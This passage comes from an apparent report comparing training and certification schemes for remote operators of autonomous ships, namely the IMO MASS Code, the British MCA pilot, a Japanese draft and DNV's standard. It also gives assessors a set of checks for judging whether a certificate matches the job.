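The minimum for all three phases is 200 hours. The CMOROC team, which also started with qualified officers, proposed 15 weeks of courses for its basic programme alone, while the British operational course can be completed in five days. This gap suggests that nobody yet has a firm basis for deciding how long a course should be.

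An operator receives the operational certificate at the end of Phase I and may then keep a navigational watch without having logged any hours in a ROC. The company must first train the operator on its own procedures, the ROC and the vessel. Employers should therefore treat a new certificate as evidence that the operator has completed a course and its assessments, not as evidence of experience.

MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Training Record Book* (2025) has sensible protections against careless signatures. Only holders of a management certificate may confirm tasks, they may not sign a block of tasks together, and the master countersigns each section. But the book contains more than 100 tasks, so 120 hours allow about an hour for each. The tasks include loading cargo, towing, anchoring and manoeuvring in restricted visibility, which a survey vessel may not meet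 in 15 days. Drills can cover emergencies and system failures that do not occur in that time, and an assessor should find out which entries in a completed book came from drills.

The scheme will also be hard to start because it relies on people who already hold its certificates. Instructors need one of the new certificates and 400 hours of service in a ROC. The people who sign the record book need a management certificate, which they can get only after someone who already has one has signed their record book. The MCA will presumably have to accept other evidence from the first group.

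### One row of the British tables

MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework Competency Tables* follow the STCW pattern, with an added identification number for each item. This row comes from the operational level, under the competence "Establish and monitor connectivity between the ROC and vessel":

| Item | KUP | Methods for demonstrating competence | Criteria for evaluating competence |
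|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | Monitor any degradation of connectivity and assess its impact on the vessel's functions | One or more of: approved training programme, simulator training, practical training, examination | The operator correctly recognises and monitors the degraded link, and follows the procedure for responding to it |

An assessor can observe the behaviour that the criterion describes, provided that a written procedure exists. The weak point is the third column, which requires only "one or more" of four methods, so a candidate could satisfy the row in a written examination without ever seeing a link deteriorate. The same four methods appear beside item after item, whether the candidate has to define a term or transfer control of a vessel.

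Some neighbouring rows have criteria that leave less room for argument than "correctly recognises". One requires the operator to stop the job when the vessel needs more bandwidth than is safely available, although it still needs a figure for the bandwidth. Another requires that a transfer between control positions cause no loss of control.

The training provider has to supply much of what is missing. The MCA requires simulators that can reproduce a degraded link and its effects on the vessel and the ROC. For practical tests, the provider must give instructors a pass or fail criterion and set a time limit. It must also monitor and record simulated assessments, keep evidence for audits and offer an appeals process. Two approved providers could set different time limits for the same item, so an employer comparing their candidates would need to see the limits as well as the certificates.

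### Keeping a British certificate valid

To renew a certificate under the pilot, an operator needs a refresher course and 400 hours of service over at least 50 days within five years. The service averages about an hour and a half a week, but an operator could complete it all in the first year and do no remote work for the next four.

The model of fading skills from the section on training requirements gives a rough idea of the risk. With the same values as before, 60 months without practice bring the error rate almost back to the untrained 10%:

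error rate = 10% − 9% × e^(−60/24) = 9.3%

On those assumptions, operators would lose almost all the benefit of training before the refresher. The figures are illustrative, and skills that operators use on every watch should fade much less. But a company would be unwise to wait five years between refreshers on rare emergencies just because the certificate is valid that long.

The MCA also describes a return route for operators who have left the industry and cannot meet the renewal conditions. They need 300 hours over at least 40 days in the previous five years, so anyone away for all five years does not qualify. The route mainly helps people who narrowly missed the normal requirement. The MCA intends to set out the full rules for refresher training and re-certification after the pilot scheme.

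### The Japanese draft

In June 2026, Kondo presented draft requirements for discussion, with 19 items for Level 1 and six for Level 2. Candidates at either level need courses in radar, automatic radar plotting and electronic charts. They also need a certificate that would allow them to keep watch on the ship concerned, given its size and area of navigation. (The English version calls this a "marine engineer's certificate", which is probably a mistranslation.) For Level 1, the draft also accepts certified deck officers who have kept watch on ships of that size in that area. For Level 2, it accepts a Level 1 operator whom the assessor recognises as equally competent.

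These conditions hardly distinguish the two levels, although a Level 2 operator decides on evasive action. The draft curriculum does distinguish them, as its Level 2 course is for people with sea experience equivalent to a responsible position on board. The conditions also omit the five years at sea that Kato suggested after the simulator experiments. If the authors consider this experience necessary, they should put it in the entry requirements, because a college can easily overlook it if it appears only in a course description.

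The draft has stricter requirements for evidence. Examiners assess the items with examinations and approved simulator training or practical exercises. Five of the six Level 2 items also require an approved record of service, either at sea or as a remote operator. The exception is carrying out an evasive manoeuvre, which an examiner can test in a simulator without endangering anyone. Because either kind of service counts, experienced remote operators could in time qualify for these items using their experience ashore.

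Several items describe abilities that STCW does not cover, such as combining data from instruments with different delays or picturing the real surroundings from digital information. Besides the missing criteria noted earlier, the draft has no renewal period.

### DNV's scheme

DNV, a Norwegian classification society, entered this field five years before IMO adopted the Code. DNV explained in *Supporting remote control operations in shipping* that the technology was in place but nobody had defined what competence operators needed. It published two documents to fill the gap. *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021) sets out a basic list of competencies, and *Certification scheme for remote control centre operators* (2021) covers how to develop, assess and certify them. DNV issued a new edition of the competence standard in October 2022, while the 2021 certification scheme remained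 current. A certificate based on the standard should therefore state the edition.

DNV's standard has a wider scope than the British pilot, covering operators who support a crew on board from a few displays as well as those who control a ship. The 2022 edition suggests minimum knowledge and skills in navigation, machinery, communication and cargo. Companies are supposed to add details from their own manuals and the equipment supplier's. Two people with certificates based on the standard may therefore have very different jobs, so an employer needs to check which operations a certificate covers.

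Candidates gain experience in a control centre, but the certifying body can accept relevant work in other industries instead, evaluating it case by case. This is the clearest route into any of these schemes for people from outside shipping. It may be justified for some skills. Someone who has flown drones over a delayed link has probably learned to allow for the delay, but not how a loaded ship turns in a strong current.

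### MASSPeople and the industry code

MASSPeople is a working group and does not issue certificates. Fugro, a survey company that operates uncrewed vessels, founded it in 2021 with support from SeaBot Maritime, the training company whose Plymouth course the MCA recognised. Ocean News' *Nine Flag States and MASSPeople to Collaborate* reported that nine flag states had joined by 2022: Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Poland. Their participation matters because flag states will decide which certificates to accept.

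The group's founding members said it wanted standards for people to change at the same time as the technology. In late 2023 they proposed new competency standards, aligned with STCW, to an IMO working group, according to IMarEST (2023), a professional body for marine engineers and scientists. The Code that IMO adopted contains general requirements but no competency tables, so a flag state that wants tables still has to find or write them.

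Fugro and SeaBot Maritime also appear among the about 31 organisations that MCA (2025) lists as participants in the group behind the British pilot. Companies that run ROCs and courses know the work well, but they have an interest in how long and costly the training becomes. If the British pilot and the MASSPeople standards agree on a point, that may be because the same people contributed to both.

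The British trade body Maritime UK has published a voluntary industry code of practice for autonomous ships. The code can help a company organise its training, but following it does not certify an individual operator.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme and status | Entry requirement | Evidence accepted | Ship-specific training | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code: non-mandatory | Level not less than STCW | Demonstration and evaluation; method left open | On assignment to a ship | Flag state may count remote service when an officer renews a certificate |
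| MGN 703: current British guidance | Workboat Code certificate for the role | Completed training | Required before keeping a watch | Refresh training "as required" |
| British pilot: voluntary | Workboat Code, STCW or fishing vessel certificate | Course assessments; record book for management level | Required, but separate from the certificate | 400 hours over 50 days in five years, plus a refresher |
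| Japanese draft | Watchkeeping certificate for the ship's size and area, plus three courses | Examination and simulator; service record for most Level 2 items | Includes the ship's autonomous navigation system | No period given |
| DNV: private scheme | Takes account of earlier competence | Assessment and time in a control centre, or relevant experience elsewhere | Company adds details of its own systems | Includes re-certification |

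The British and Japanese authorities and IMO all build on the qualifications of ships' officers, which is consistent with most of the research on what operators need. They differ on what to add. The British pilot has the most complete set of rules for running courses, and the Japanese draft more closely matches the work of watching several cargo ships. A college could reasonably combine the Japanese items with the British requirements for simulators, assessors and records.

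The schemes also cover different vessels. The British pilot is for operators of uncrewed vessels under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage, while the Code applies to smaller cargo ships only by invitation. An operator qualified under the pilot may therefore never have worked with the kind of ship IMO mainly wrote the Code for.

### Four checks for an assessor

A certificate can be genuine and current and still be poor evidence that its holder can do a particular job. An assessor can examine the items behind it with four questions:

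- **Can the assessor trace the item to a hazard?** There should be an entry in the ship's risk assessment that becomes more likely or more harmful if the operator lacks this ability. If there is none, the item may be unnecessary, or the risk assessment may be incomplete.
- **Is the criterion observable?** Two assessors watching the same recording should be able to agree on whether the candidate met it.
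- **Did the test include degraded conditions?** The candidate should have worked with a poor link, failed sensors or too many alarms, and not just described what to do.
- **Is the certificate tied to a system and a concept of operations?** It should be clear which ships, ROC, software, modes of operation and number of ships the test covered.

The table applies these questions to one item from each scheme.

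| Item | Hazard | Observable criterion | Degraded conditions | System and concept of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code: familiarisation with the ship and ROC | Indirectly, through unfamiliar controls or procedures | None given | Covers emergency duties, but requires no test | Yes |
| MGN 703: explain how cameras and screens affect the judgement of distance | Yes, passing too close to another vessel | Only the explanation | Not in this item | Not in this item |
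| British pilot: monitor a degraded link | Yes, acting on old or missing information | Yes, if there is a written procedure | Only if the provider tests it in practice | No, the certificate is generic |
| Japanese draft: combine data with different delays | Yes, misjudging another ship's position | None given | Yes, delay is part of the task | Partly, through training on the ship's navigation system |
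| DNV: time in a control centre, or relevant experience elsewhere | Not to a particular one | Time is countable, competence is not | Depends on the experience | Decided case by case |

None of the items passes all four checks, as is to be expected of general rules. A company can fill most of the gaps without waiting for the regulator.

Assessing the item from MGN 703 requires a practical task, because a candidate might explain the problem well and still misjudge distances. The assessor can show the candidate several vessels on the actual display, ask how far away each one is, and compare the answers with radar.

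For the Japanese item, the assessor has to decide how accurate the candidate must be. In the earlier example, the radar data and the camera picture were eight seconds apart. A ship moving at 20 knots, or 10.3 metres a second, would then appear in two places about 82 metres apart (8 × 10.3). In the open sea that difference hardly matters, but in a narrow channel it could put the ship on the wrong side. The pass mark should therefore depend on the waters in the concept of operations.

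The British item needs a time limit and a live exercise, such as the frozen picture with a crossing ship described in the section on training requirements. For DNV's item, the assessor can ask the candidate to match each period of earlier work to a competency, then test the competencies that work doesn't cover. For the Code's familiarisation, a short unaided run through the ship's emergency procedures would show more than a signed checklist.

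### When a valid certificate is not enough

Suppose a company wants an officer to watch three container ships. The officer has an unlimited STCW certificate and has completed the British operational course and 120 hours with a 12-metre survey vessel. Under the pilot scheme, the new certificate does not restrict vessel size, because the seagoing certificate determines that. The officer could therefore be eligible on paper, although the course and the 120 hours concerned a small vessel with nobody on board.

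The company still lacks evidence of how the officer handles a ship that takes far longer to stop, whether they can follow three ships at once, and how well they hand over two of them when the third gets into difficulty. It could test these directly and record the result in an internal authorisation, valid only for a specified ship class, ROC, software version, modes of operation and maximum number of ships.

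Such an authorisation also needs to lapse at the right time. Under the Code, certain software updates and changes to the concept of operations can trigger an additional survey of the ship or the ROC. Chapter 14 has no matching trigger for reassessing the operators, who are familiarised when they join a ship. A company can close this gap by deciding whether the operators need a new test whenever a change triggers an additional survey.
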